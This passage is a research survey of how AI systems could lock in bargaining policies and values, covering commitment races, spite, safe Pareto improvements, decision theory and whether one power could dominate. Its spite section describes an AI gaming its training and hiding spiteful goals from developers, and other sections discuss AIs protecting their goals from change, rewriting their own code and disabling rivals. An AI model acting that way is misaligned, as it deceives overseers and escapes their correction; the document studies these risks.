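An agent commits "first" in the sense used here if it commits before learning of the other's commitment, even if the other's came earlier in time. An AI that can predict a rival's future commitment may face pressure to give way before the rival has even made it, and can avoid that pressure only by committing before it has made the prediction. One drastic way to do so is to become "updateless", which means acting on the policy that would have seemed best before learning anything about the present situation. Kokotajlo compares this to making many commitments at once.

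Agents that fix their bargaining policies early could end up at war even if they only wanted to protect themselves. In Kokotajlo's example, two AGIs think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies severely. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet and find themselves committed to all-out war.

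Both solutions are respectable rules for dividing gains. The Nash solution picks the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. They often agree, but not always. Suppose Alice can gain 6 while Bob gains 12, every extra unit for Alice reduces Bob's gain by 2, and neither can gain more than 12. The Nash solution is 6 for Alice and 12 for Bob, because 6 × 12 is 72 and no other deal gives a larger product. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is 8 each, or two thirds of the maximum. If Alice uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and Bob uses the Nash solution, she demands 8, he demands 12, and each sees the other's demand as bullying.

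One objection is that no intelligent agent would make such a crude commitment. Kokotajlo answers that agents will weigh thinking longer against committing early, and that the race pushes them to stop thinking sooner than is good for the group. A second objection is that people rarely fight over threats today. Kokotajlo replies that an AI could make a lifelong commitment by editing its code, and that some AIs may be harder to retaliate against than any human. A third is that an AI gullible enough to fall for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for many other silly arguments, and so be harmless. Kokotajlo hopes this is right but wouldn't count on it.

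The argument is weakest on how strong the pressure to commit early will be. An early commitment helps an agent only if others learn of it in time and then give in, so an agent that expects its rivals to be equally stubborn has little reason to hurry. Kokotajlo isn't certain that the problem is a big one, but wouldn't be surprised if solving bargaining mattered more than giving AI the right values.

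*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), originally proposed that an agent could resist pressure from a rival's predicted commitments by making its own commitments before simulating the rival. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The remaining claim is that the proposal could keep a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster. That would help two agents that each demanded 51%, but it may do little for two that each demanded 60%.

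### Standards and beliefs absorbed in training

An AI could also acquire a rigid bargaining policy without deciding to commit to one. Torges points out that systems trained together usually lose reward when they fail to agree, so they learn to reach agreement with counterparts like those in training. Two developers working separately may each produce a system that bargains well with systems from the same developer but badly with the other developer's.

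An AI system might refuse offers it considers unfair even when refusal means war. Evolution-like training could favour this habit because it makes a system harder to exploit, or the system could copy it from people. Its standard of fairness might not be written in the code as an explicit rule, in which case developers would find it hard to notice, let alone coordinate on.

Torges draws an analogy with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. In a 2005 study by Joseph Henrich and colleagues, the average offer among Western university students was usually between 42% and 48%, while averages across fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. A 2004 meta-analysis by Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen found systematic cultural differences in how people respond to offers, though not in what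 they propose. Most studies that put players from different cultures together found less cooperation than among players from the same culture, but Torges treats this as weak evidence because distrust of strangers would have the same effect. These results suggest that upbringing can teach different standards, but the lock-in claim also depends on how hard those standards are to change, which the studies don't show.

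Beliefs about opponents can cause the same problem. Suppose an AI would lose 30 units by giving in to a threat and 100 if the threat were carried out. It should resist if it thinks the chance that the threat is real is below 30%. An AI trained among habitual bluffers might put the chance at 10% and resist, even though its rival, trained among more cautious opponents, intends to carry out the threat.

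A bargaining policy can keep an AI from getting the evidence that would normally correct a mistaken belief. An AI that always gives in because it believes threats are real never finds out which ones were bluffs. If it always resists instead, it may learn of its mistake only from a catastrophe. Torges adds that behaviour in strategic settings often fits several theories of what the other agent is like, so two systems could see the same events and still disagree.

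Torges discusses several things that could prevent this outcome. Developers might release early systems that bargain badly with each other, and adjust them until they bargain well. Many developers might install the same bargaining module because it works best, although even identical training procedures can give different results when the initial random settings differ. Capable systems might also reason their way to a standard that both can accept. Torges thinks this could happen but sees no guarantee that training will select for it. This route is therefore most worrying where progress is fast, developers work in isolation, and their systems first meet when the stakes are already high.

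### Designs that cannot prove what they will do

Some conflicts happen because the parties can't credibly share what they know. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) call a conflict costly if all the agents involved would have preferred another available outcome, and ask why intelligent agents would end up in one. Political scientists have long asked the same about war, and private information is one of their main answers.

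Suppose Alice and Bob are contesting a resource worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. Bob thinks they are equally likely to win, so he expects 40 from fighting and will concede at most 60. Alice has a secret weapon that gives her an 80% chance of winning, so she expects 70 from fighting and rejects his best offer. If Bob knew about the weapon, he would expect only 10 from fighting, and both would prefer any deal that gave Alice between 70 and 90 to war. But he has no reason to take her word for it, since she would want him to believe in the weapon even if it didn't exist, and showing it to him might let him build a defence.

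AIs might be able to solve this problem in ways that people can't. Alice could let an inspector that both sides trust examine her weapon and report only her chance of winning. She could also make a conditional commitment, such as a promise to disarm if and only if Bob's program contains the same promise. Both remedies depend on how the AIs are built. An inspector can't vouch for a neural network if nobody can tell what it will do by examining its internals. Conditional commitments also need careful design, because if Alice's and Bob's programs each work by simulating the other, neither may ever finish.

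An early choice of architecture could leave a whole generation of systems without the ability to let others verify their promises. Adding this ability later might be dangerous during a tense rivalry, because opening a system to inspection can expose its weaknesses. Some checks may also take too much computation to be practical. These limits would fix the bargaining policy by ruling out promises that others can't verify, even ones the AI would otherwise make.

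An AI's inability to prove its commitments is probably the easiest of these problems to outgrow. An AI that can't be inspected might still build a successor that can, and DiGiovanni's model allows abilities to change before T. The same limitation can also prevent conflict, because it keeps the AI from making credible threats, such as a commitment to demand 60%. Better inspection tools wouldn't remove all conflict, since the agents in DiGiovanni's model can make incompatible demands even though they have no private information.

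### Preferences for conflict

The agents discussed so far want to avoid fighting, other things being equal. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton consider agents that don't. They call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it wants to frustrate other agents' preferences as an end in itself. This definition covers general malice, hatred of a particular group and vengefulness, but not punishment meant only as a deterrent.

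A simple spiteful agent maximises *r*₁ − α*r*₂, where *r*₁ is its own reward, *r*₂ is the other agent's reward, and α measures the strength of its spite. If α is 0, it ignores the other agent's reward. If α is 0.5, it will give up as much as half a unit of its own reward to reduce the other's by one unit. If α is 1, it cares only about the difference between the two rewards.

Spite shrinks the range of deals that both sides prefer to war. Suppose a fight would destroy 70% of a resource and give each agent an even chance of winning the remaining 30%. Each expects to get 15% from fighting, so without spite, both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than 15%. Now suppose each agent values an outcome at its own share minus α times the other's share, with α at 0.5. Fighting is then worth 15 − 0.5 × 15, or 7.5, to each. A share of *x*% is worth *x* − 0.5(100 − *x*), which exceeds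 7.5 only if *x* is more than about 38. Both agents would have accepted a 65–35 split without spite, but the one that gets 35% now prefers war. When α reaches 1, no split is better than fighting for both agents, and only an even split is as good for both.

Training can reward this objective directly. If a developer runs two agents against each other and keeps the one with the higher score, each does best by maximising its own score minus the other's, so α is 1. If the developer instead rewards each of *n* agents for how far its score exceeds the group's average, α towards each rival is 1/(*n* − 1), which is 1 for two agents and 1/9 for ten.

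In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, Caspar Oesterheld describes the same incentive in tournaments between strategies that people submit. Suppose a player can secretly take 100 points from an opponent without gaining or losing any itself. It has no reason to do so if prizes depend on points, but it always does if they depend on rank, and it would even give up a few of its own points for the chance. Harming a random opponent matters less as the number of players grows, but if two leading contenders recognise each other, one's loss is again the other's gain. Oesterheld suggests splitting the players into two groups, so that each plays only against the other group and is ranked only within its own. Nobody then gains rank by harming an opponent, although each strategy faces only about half as many opponents. Since the fix is easy, this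 kind of spite seems avoidable if developers think to avoid it.

Macé and colleagues describe other ways spite could arise. Rivals may concede more to an agent that doesn't mind a damaging fight, so training could favour spite because it wins concessions. An AI might also copy vengefulness from human examples, or learn to punish and then overdo it. In one of their cases, agents cooperate in training because each would punish any betrayal forever. Since no agent betrays another, the punishment never happens, and training never penalises it for being too harsh.

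Timing matters because an AI may eventually understand its training well enough to game it, scoring highly for strategic reasons such as getting its developers to release it with its goals intact. In the scenario that Macé and colleagues examine, an AI begins with a loose set of motives that tend to earn reward. These later form a coherent goal, and the AI realises that scoring well is the best way to achieve it. If the goal includes a desire to harm rivals by then, penalising spiteful behaviour may only teach the AI to hide that desire. Macé and colleagues focus on preferences because they expect them to be more stable than other parts of a policy, since agents generally try to preserve what they value.

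This account holds only if early training shapes motives predictably and those motives survive in the final goal. Macé and colleagues don't know whether either is true. If the order in which an AI learns things matters little, early spite has no special importance, though a competitive objective could still produce spite at the end of training. Human evolution gives mixed evidence. According to Macé and colleagues, people rarely want to seriously harm others unconditionally, but almost everywhere they want to punish those they believe have done wrong.

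### What each route fixes

The routes differ in what they fix, and only spite fixes a value. Two AIs could have exactly the same values, each wanting as much of a resource as it can get and not caring what happens to its rival. They could still differ in whether they have bound themselves to demand 60%, whether they assume that threats are bluffs, and whether they are open to inspection. These differences can give them very different bargaining policies and get them into very different numbers of wars. But if only one of them were spiteful, their values would differ too.

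| What becomes fixed | Example | How it could happen early | Main weakness of the argument | Is it a value? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A preference | Wanting rivals to do badly | Competitive reward, before the AI games its training | Early motives may not survive in the final goal | Yes |
| A commitment | An unconditional demand for 60% | A race to commit before a rival does | Agents may see the danger and wait | No |
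| A standard or belief | "Less than 45% is unfair", or "threats are usually bluffs" | Separate training with different counterparts | Contact between systems may correct it | No |
| A capability | Being unable to prove a promise | An early choice of architecture | Later systems may gain the ability | No |

If every powerful actor became spiteful and stayed that way, this would be an ordinary case of value lock-in. Their values would span a much narrower range than before, just as if they had all adopted one religion. Saved copies, resets and supervision could preserve spite as well as they could preserve a faith. A single spiteful AI among many actors with other values would not amount to value lock-in.

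Locked-in commitments, standards or incapacities, by contrast, could leave a world's values as varied as ever.

Some cases are near the boundaries between standards, preferences and commitments. An AI that rejects a 40% share because it believes that insisting on half usually works has a standard, while one that rejects it because it cares about equality for its own sake has a preference. DiGiovanni counts a deliberate change to one's own values as a commitment, but the table classes it as a preference because the new values are what lasts. Kokotajlo's two AGIs began with different standards of bullying and then wrote them into their code. That made them commitments, because the code would still make an AGI fight if it later changed its mind about what counts as bullying.

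## Whether the AI itself would want to undo the lock-in

An AI that has written a demand into its code may later regret it, but an AI that reveres a particular religion will probably never wish to be an atheist, because it would judge atheism by that religion's standards. This is the main reason to expect values to be harder to change than bargaining policies. However, some bargaining policies are also self-protecting, and two agents that both regret their policies may still be unable to agree on replacements.

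### Goals protect themselves, and costly habits usually don't

Stephen Omohundro set out the argument about goals in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). An agent that loves books would refuse an offer to alter it so that it enjoys burning them. The altered agent would be content, but the agent making the decision wants books to survive and can foresee that its future self would destroy them. Bostrom later called this tendency goal-content integrity and argued that agents with very different final goals (things wanted for their own sake) would share it.

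The same reasoning gives the opposite result for a bargaining policy that an agent holds only as a means to an end. If Alice wants territory, and her habit of rejecting every offer below 45% keeps starting wars that leave her with 10%, the habit loses her territory. She already has a reason to drop it, without any change in what she wants.

Both halves of this contrast have exceptions. An agent whose final goal is to do whatever is right, and which is unsure what that is, would welcome good reasons to change its more specific opinions. Omohundro and Bostrom also describe agents that would gain by changing their goals because others can observe those goals. In Omohundro's example, an agent adds a desire for revenge, even when revenge would leave it worse off, and lets an opponent see this desire in order to deter an attack. In Bostrom's, an agent comes to value keeping its promises for its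 own sake so that others will trust it with deals. The agent would then protect the new goal like any other, so a bargaining policy that began as a means can become a value the agent defends.

### The case that capable AIs would fix the problem themselves

People who doubt that bargaining policies will stay fixed can make a strong case. An AI able to wage a ruinous war would probably be far better at strategy than people are, so it should foresee the ruin, and its own goals would give it a strong reason to look for a way to avoid it. It might have tools that human negotiators lack, such as trusted inspectors and conditional commitments. It also wouldn't need to bargain well from its first day, only by the time a failure could be catastrophic. This argument doesn't apply to values, because greater intelligence would only make an AI better at pursuing the values it already has.

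DiGiovanni concedes much of this. Safe Pareto improvements leave every party better off by definition. DiGiovanni expects that AIs advanced enough to cause a catastrophe will use them without anyone's help, but calls this "arguably not overwhelmingly likely".

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, Bales rejects a general argument that sophisticated AI systems should all maximise expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). The argument is that exploitable systems act incompetently and sophisticated systems act competently, so sophisticated systems should all choose in this unexploitable way. Bales concludes that more modest versions of the argument may succeed. Even a sound version wouldn't settle whether an AI would want to undo the lock-in, because two perfect maximisers of expected utility can still go to war.

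Torges illustrates this with the Cuban Missile Crisis. Both governments would have regarded total nuclear war as a moral catastrophe, and each may have preferred even complete surrender, yet they came close to such a war. Torges argues that a superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev could have faced the same danger, because bargaining skill doesn't determine which of several acceptable deals two sides will settle on.

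### Two rational agents playing Chicken

Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing a resource worth 100, and each can either hold out for 60 or yield. If both hold, they fight and get 10 each. If one holds and the other yields, the first gets 60 and the second 40. If both yield, they get 50 each. Let *p* be the probability that Bob holds. Alice then expects:

- 10*p* + 60(1 − *p*) = 60 − 50*p* if she holds
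- 40*p* + 50(1 − *p*) = 50 − 10*p* if she yields

These are equal when *p* is 1/4. If each agent holds with probability 1/4, neither can do better by changing policy alone, which game theorists call a mixed equilibrium. Both hold in 1/4 × 1/4, or 1 in 16, of their encounters. Each averages 47.5, less than the 50 each would get from an even split, and both would prefer any peaceful outcome to the fight.

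Neither agent has miscalculated, so making them smarter wouldn't change the result. The game has two other equilibria without fighting, in which one agent always holds and the other always yields, but Alice and Bob would have to agree on who yields. If they played the mixed equilibrium in eleven separate disputes, they would more likely than not fight at least once. Agents that expect to meet repeatedly could learn to take turns instead.

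The calculation is also somewhat reassuring. If a fight would leave each agent with −950 instead of 10, the equilibrium probability of holding falls to 1 in 100, and the chance of a fight to 1 in 10,000. The expected loss from fighting, compared with an even split, falls from 2.5 to 0.1. Agents that understood each other this well would rarely fight a ruinous war. For such a war to be likely, at least one of them would have to misjudge the other, be unable to back down, or care little about the damage, perhaps because most of it falls on bystanders.

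Alice has a reason to want the situation repaired, but she can't repair it alone. If she switched to always yielding, Bob would always hold once he found out, and she would get 40 instead of 47.5. She wants both of them to stop holding, and she will give up her own policy only as part of a deal.

### Bargaining over how to bargain

To make that deal, Alice and Bob need a rule for choosing its terms. They must bargain over that rule, and then over how to settle their disagreement about it, which starts the regress that Torges describes.

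The two fairness rules over which Kokotajlo's AGIs went to war illustrate this. In the earlier example, the Nash solution gives Alice 6 and Bob 12, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them 8 each. Suppose Alice and Bob see that fighting over the rule would be foolish and agree to pick one by lottery. They still have to set the odds, and the two rules disagree about those too. Under the Nash solution, the lottery must pick the Nash rule every time, because 6 × 12 is still the largest product available. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, each should get the same fraction of the best result the lottery could give them, which is about 6.9 for Alice and 10.3 for Bob.

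In this case the disagreement shrinks with each level the agents move up. At the next level, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Alice 6.4 and Bob 11.2, and each further level brings it closer to 6 and 12. But Alice can foresee this, and if she was prepared to fight for 8, she has no obvious reason to join a procedure that ends at 6.

Torges's argument shows that rationality alone doesn't pick out a rule, but agents could still agree on one. People with very different ideas of fairness often accept a coin toss or a court because they prefer a tolerable procedure now to their favourite one after a long fight. AIs may do the same unless their ideas of fairness have already become rigid.

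### A repair that needs no agreement about fairness

Safe Pareto improvements avoid part of the regress, because the agents can keep their incompatible demands and change only what happens when the demands clash. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, two agents negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share, and the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Each then adds a clause that applies only if the other has added one too. Under this clause, if their demands clash, both will propose trying to take over without doomsday devices, and if the proposals match, they will do that instead. In another version, the agents simulate a war and honour the result.

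Such a clause can backfire if it makes the agents bolder. Suppose Alice and Bob replace the fight in their game of Chicken with an outcome that gives each of them 40, the same as yielding to a demand for 60. If each still held a quarter of the time, each would expect about 49.4 instead of 47.5. But holding would now never be worse than yielding. Both choices give 40 if the other agent holds, and holding gives 60 rather than 50 if the other agent yields. Both agents would start to hold every time and get 40 each, less than the 47.5 they expected before they added the clause.

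DiGiovanni therefore looks for a guarantee that taking part won't raise the other side's demands. One candidate is participation independence, under which an agent demands exactly what it would have demanded if its counterpart had refused to take part. DiGiovanni and colleagues showed in 2024 that, under certain assumptions, agents would each choose to join the same improvement, and none would end up worse off than if it had fully conceded. These assumptions are strong, since the agents must commit independently of each other, must not expect those who opt out to bargain harder against those who join, and must be able to verify how each other's programs would have responded to different commitments. Without such conditions, agents may also insist on different improvements and end up back where they started.

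Capable AIs therefore have a promising repair, but it works best for agents that can inspect each other and haven't yet made crude commitments.

### Which policies their holders would defend

Agents with a preference for conflict may not want any repair. The spiteful agent in the previous section's example, which subtracts half of its rival's share from its own, values a fight at 7.5 and a 35–65 split at only 2.5. Without spite it would accept that split, so losing its spite looks to it like a way to get a worse deal. It might still agree to change if others refused to deal with spiteful agents. It values an even split at 25, so if it could get one only by deleting its spite and proving it had done so, it would prefer deletion to a fight.

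By contrast, an agent's attitude to its own unconditional commitment changes with events. Before a clash, it values the commitment because it may get 60 instead of 50. During a clash, it would rather yield and get 40 than fight and get 10, but it can no longer yield. Because regret tends to come too late to help, an AI that becomes wise before it can bind itself is much safer than one that becomes wise afterwards.

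Beliefs are easier to correct, although an AI that judges them by its current beliefs can also want to keep them. In the earlier example, an AI loses 30 if it gives in to a threat and 100 if the threat is carried out. An AI that thinks the threat has a 10% chance of being real expects to lose 10 by resisting. It would refuse to become more fearful, because it would then give in and lose 30. At 50%, the expected loss from resisting is 50, so the AI would refuse to become bolder. Yet both AIs would want to find out whether this particular threat is a bluff, whereas the zealot may have good reason to avoid anything that could weaken the faith. An AI that insists on half only because insisting usually works is just as open to correction as these two.

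Missing capabilities should be the easiest to repair, since an AI that can't prove it will keep its promises loses deals it wants to make. But some agents will prefer to stay as they are. In the earlier example of the secret weapon, Bob would concede as much as 60 while he couldn't tell how strong Alice was. If she has only a 20% chance of winning and lets him find out, he will expect 70 from fighting and concede no more than 30, so she would rather keep him from finding out. The advantage of secrecy may not last, because strong agents gain from inspection, and once they routinely accept it, Bob will take a refusal as a sign of weakness.

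### Decision theories that approve of themselves

Decision theories are a harder case than beliefs or capabilities, because an agent must use its current decision theory to decide whether to replace it. *On choosing how to choose* (Pettigrew 2023) calls a decision theory self-recommending if an agent that uses it to choose among decision theories is permitted to choose that same theory. The paper shows that many alternatives to expected utility theory fail this test, so an agent that used one of them would have grounds to give it up. But passing the test doesn't make a theory correct, and the test doesn't ensure that only one theory can pass.

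DiGiovanni writes that attitudes to decision theory "aren't self-correcting", citing Cooper et al. The agenda mentions this only in passing, to raise the question of whether later AIs' willingness to use safe Pareto improvements might depend on the attitudes of earlier AIs and humans, even if nobody locked those attitudes in.

*Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, a blog post, gives a more optimistic answer for causal decision theory (CDT), which tells an agent to judge an action only by what the action would cause. According to the post, any sufficiently powerful intelligence built to use CDT would soon modify itself to stop using it.

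The usual test case is Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor offers an agent a closed box and an open box containing $1,000. The predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) takes both boxes because its choice can't change what is already inside. It usually finds the closed box empty. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the world, which here is taking only the closed box.

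Suppose a CDT agent can rewrite itself on Monday. If the predictor will examine it on Tuesday, becoming an agent that takes one box would cause the predictor to put in the million, so the agent makes the change. If the predictor examined it on Sunday, the change can't affect the contents, so the agent leaves itself disposed to take both boxes. The agent has stopped using plain CDT, as the post predicts, but its new rule still treats Sunday's predictions differently from Tuesday's. An agent that started with evidential decision theory would take one box in both cases. Both agents were free to improve themselves and both approve of the result, but their policies still differ because they started with different decision theories.

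In bargaining, this could decide who gives way. Suppose Bob studied Alice's design on Sunday, concluded that she would accept 40 rather than fight, and committed to demanding 60. When Alice rewrites herself on Monday, she can make herself stand firm against anyone who commits later. But standing firm against Bob would cause a fight and get her only 10, so she remains willing to accept 40 from him. This weakness does her no harm if Bob never learned what she was like before the rewrite, or if she has no serious rivals until after it.

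Agents might also come to behave alike without changing their decision theories. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, note that an agent facing Newcomb's problem should perhaps suspect that it is a simulation, run by the predictor to find out what the real agent will do. If so, CDT could recommend taking one box, because doing so might cause the predictor to fill the real box. They study how far this approach extends to other problems. Where it works, a CDT agent could correct some of its behaviour by changing its beliefs about where it is.

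Developers may also shift these attitudes without meaning to. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, training a language model on games against copies of itself made it 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct theory. One commenter suggested that AI companies would correct such effects because they have strong commercial reasons to want their AIs to coordinate. Another replied that companies would be satisfied with the kind of rule a CDT agent adopts when it rewrites itself, and would have little reason to care how their AIs reason about, for example, cooperation with distant civilisations.

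### A policy of resisting threats

Some people think smart agents could largely solve the problem by making threats unprofitable. In the game of Chicken, Alice could always accept an even split and, if Bob demanded 60, give in 79% of the time. Bob would then get 60 when she gave in and 10 when they fought, for an average of 0.79 × 60 + 0.21 × 10 = 49.5. That is less than the 50 he could get by asking for half, so he asks for half if he understands her policy. If he demands 60 anyway, they still avoid a fight 79% of the time.

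People who worry about AI conflict reply that Bob may have committed himself before he knew Alice's policy, perhaps expecting her to give in every time. His demand is a mistake given her actual policy, but he can no longer withdraw it, so she will still fight him 21% of the time, even if his choice looks irrational in hindsight.

A defender can answer that if Alice's policy is the sensible one, a clever Bob should have expected it. Whether this defence works depends on how well very capable agents can predict each other before either has revealed its commitments. If they predict well, policies like Alice's should spread and threats should become rare. But if different policies look sensible to different agents, some will guess wrong. Alice's policy also depends on a shared idea of what is fair. If Bob sincerely thinks 60 is his fair share, he will regard her insistence on half as the threat,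 and may resist it by the same method.

### Leaving the work to later AIs

Torges argues that today's developers' ignorance is an advantage in one respect, even though later AIs will know far more about bargaining, which seems a good reason to leave the problem to them. Two developers that don't know whether their systems will end up in Alice's position or Bob's can consider the average result across both positions. The Nash solution, which gives 6 and 12, averages 9 for each developer, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives 8 in either position. If the developers care about the average, they both prefer the Nash solution. If they are cautious, they may both prefer the certain 8. Either way they have little to disagree about, whereas AIs that already know their positions have a conflict of interest.

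Torges gives two further reasons. People tend to fear losses more than they value gains, and to be rather insensitive to very large stakes, so they may care more about avoiding a catastrophe than about winning a larger share of space. They are also less likely to know which deals are possible. Torges draws on Young's 1989 argument that negotiators who know the full range of efficient deals immediately manoeuvre for their favourite, while those who don't know it have more reason to explore. Negotiators who explore may settle for a deal that wastes some of the possible gains, but they are less likely to deadlock.

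Developers would have trouble using this advantage. They probably can't set a network's priors or fairness rules directly, so Torges expects them to agree instead on things like rewards and training environments. In a close race, each may fix its choices before seeing the other's. If developers release a series of systems, each has a reason to hold out in the early rounds, hoping the other will adapt. Coordination is most likely when one developer is far ahead, but that developer may then be so powerful that it hardly needs to bargain. Developers may also lose this ignorance early, since a company that expects to win the race already has a view about which rules would suit it.

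DiGiovanni sees waiting as risky because AIs, or the people working with them, could make crude commitments before any AI can reason carefully about unfamiliar kinds of bargaining. It isn't clear that general progress in AI will bring that skill. Conflicts might also break out before anyone has a remedy in place.

Surrogate goals are one remedy that may depend especially on timing. An AI can give its successor an extra goal that the successor cares about slightly more than the original, so that anyone who wants to threaten it will target the extra goal. If someone carries out the threat, the original goal is unharmed. But if the AI fixes its demands before giving its successor the surrogate goal, it does so knowing that threats will no longer hurt what it cares about, so it may demand more. Others then have less reason to go along. A successor that chooses its demands after receiving the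 surrogate goal has something to lose, so it has more reason for restraint.

DiGiovanni wants to leave many of the less urgent theoretical questions to AI research assistants. Their work is hard to check, since there is often no quick way to tell whether a conceptual argument is sound. This matters more in bargaining than in most research, because an AI could act on a plausible but mistaken argument by making an irreversible commitment.

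A compromise is to leave most of the theory to later AIs and, in the meantime, avoid steps that would stop them from using it. This is much less demanding for developers than choosing the right bargaining policy now, and it fits DiGiovanni's view that later AIs would probably use safe Pareto improvements if they still could. But waiting can also close off options. If other agents are harder to bring into a safe Pareto improvement once they have committed themselves, an AI that delays its own commitment too long may lose the chance to use one.

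## How much power and time each kind of lock-in needs

An AI that keeps a bad policy does little lasting harm if it is weak or if someone soon replaces it. The two kinds of lock-in differ in how much power and time they need.

### One power or several

Finnveden and colleagues base their argument for stability on what they call a dominant institution. It has uncontested military and economic superiority, can produce as many reliably aligned AI systems as it needs, and tries to keep its power for as long as possible. If a province refuses to pay its taxes, the institution can take the money instead of bargaining for it.

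DiGiovanni's model of bargaining, by contrast, needs two agents. Clifton and colleagues likewise give examples of a "flash war" between AGI systems that emerge at around the same time and a war between separate civilisations. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein explains that theories of strategic conflict don't apply when one side is vastly stronger, because that side's losses from fighting shrink towards nothing as the gap in power grows. People who step on anthills, for example, aren't in a strategic conflict with the ants. The ants may still suffer terribly, but not because a negotiation failed.

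Much of the probability of each kind of lock-in therefore comes from different futures. Evidence that one power will dominate should usually make permanent value lock-in seem more likely and catastrophic bargaining failure less likely. There are exceptions, because a poor country can still be able to do great harm. A country that produced 90% of world output would still have to bargain with a poor neighbour that had enough nuclear weapons to destroy its cities.

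Even a dominant institution could lose its dominance if it met stronger aliens. Finnveden and colleagues report that, on the best models they know of, such a meeting is probably billions of years away. About 150 billion years from now, the expansion of space will leave only a few dozen nearby galaxies within reach, so an institution that controlled all of them by then would never meet a rival again.

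### Could one country outgrow the rest?

MacAskill expects one country or alliance to become far more powerful than the rest, because a small lead could become decisive if AI kept accelerating progress. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether this could happen through economic growth alone. If two economies both grow by 3% a year, their relative size stays the same. But AGI might let a country turn its output into more workers, who produce more output, so that larger economies grow faster. Most economists, though, don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

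Suppose each economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, and a bloc with 60% of world output stops trading with everyone else. By the time the bloc has grown tenfold, the rest of the world has grown only 2.5-fold, and the bloc's share has risen to 86%. After hundredfold growth, its share is 98%. If the bloc had started with 40%, the other countries could have traded among themselves and outgrown it. The United States produces only about 25% of world output, but it might pass half if it led in AGI, and it and its allies together already produce more than half.

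The most serious objection is that other countries can copy technology more cheaply than the leader can invent it. American AI systems would also be most valuable when combined with factories and workers abroad. If several American companies competed to advise German manufacturers, the new robots would stay in Germany, and much of the profit might too. The post concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop technology from spreading. A coup might produce a government willing to make that effort, or an American-led bloc might do so to get ahead of authoritarian countries.

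A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thinks secrets would become much easier to keep once AIs did the research, because no human employees would be left to leak them. They think even a small nation could then outgrow the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, if nobody attacked it or imposed a severe embargo.

A single company would find this harder. If it acquired $1 trillion worth of machines that could copy themselves every month, it would have $512 trillion worth after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion of productive physical capital in the rest of the world. Forethought estimates that soon after AGI, machines would take about a year to double, which makes such rapid growth unlikely. According to an added note, faster doubling is more plausible if AI has already improved its own software dramatically.

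Space could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so whoever controls the rest of the solar system will have most of the resources. If a country with 90% of the world economy divided these resources in proportion to economic output, it could keep its 90% share even after its rivals caught up technologically. But a commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long-term future* argues that a weaker country could overtake the leader by starting to build solar collectors in space before the leader does.

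### Attack, defence and head starts

Economic growth may matter less if the first powerful AI can disable its rivals before they are ready. In a draft paper, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this as a race. One power wins if the time it needs to attack is shorter than its rival's lag plus the time the rival needs to prepare a defence. If the rival lags by about 60 days, an attack takes about 6 days and a defence takes about 3 days, a single winner is almost certain. If the lag is about 15 days and an attack takes about 30 days, the probability falls to 0.3%. How long the AIs take to develop makes no difference if it is the same for both.

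Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suspect that attackers have the advantage in cyberwarfare when both sides invest little. If a defender's software has 100 flaws and each side finds one at random, the defender has only a 1% chance of having fixed the flaw the attacker found. But if the defender has fixed 90 of them, the attack fails 90% of the time, so heavy investment could shift the advantage to the defender.

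Having more AIs also discourages attack. An AI with a 90% chance of disabling any one rival has only a 35% chance of disabling all of ten rivals, if the attempts are independent. An AI that isn't sure it is ahead has another reason to defend itself first, since a more advanced rival might already be preparing to attack. The agents in the model can attack, defend or pursue other projects, but they can't negotiate. If they could make binding deals, several might survive even where a surprise attack would have worked.

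These arguments make it plausible that one country or bloc could gain a very large lead. They don't show that such a lead would leave nobody else able to do serious harm, and the post on economic growth sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader.

A power may also have to pass through a dangerous period of rivalry before it dominates. Goldstein argues that rapid growth in AI capabilities would make it hard for AIs and humans to keep to a peace deal, and the same problem could arise between rival states or AIs. Suppose Alice and Bob contest a resource worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. Bob has a 60% chance of winning today, so he expects 50 from fighting. In a year, Alice's progress will cut his chance to 20%. She will then expect 70 from fighting, so she will leave him no more than 30. Both would do better under a binding deal that gave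 Bob 55 and Alice 45 than by fighting today. But if Alice can't bind herself, Bob may attack before his chances fall.

The war follows from the shift in power and the lack of a binding promise, so it can happen even if neither side has a rigid bargaining policy. It would be a case of bargaining lock-in only if something fixed early, such as the design of Alice's systems, had left her unable to make such a promise. Much of the danger of AI conflict during a race for dominance is therefore not evidence for bargaining lock-in.

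### Several powers with fixed values

Value lock-in can also happen without a dominant institution if territory is much easier to defend than to conquer, a condition known as defence-dominance. Defence-dominance has never lasted on Earth. Castles and trenches protected defenders only until attackers found ways to overcome them. MacAskill thinks space could be different, because star systems might remain easy to defend even after everyone has the best possible technology.

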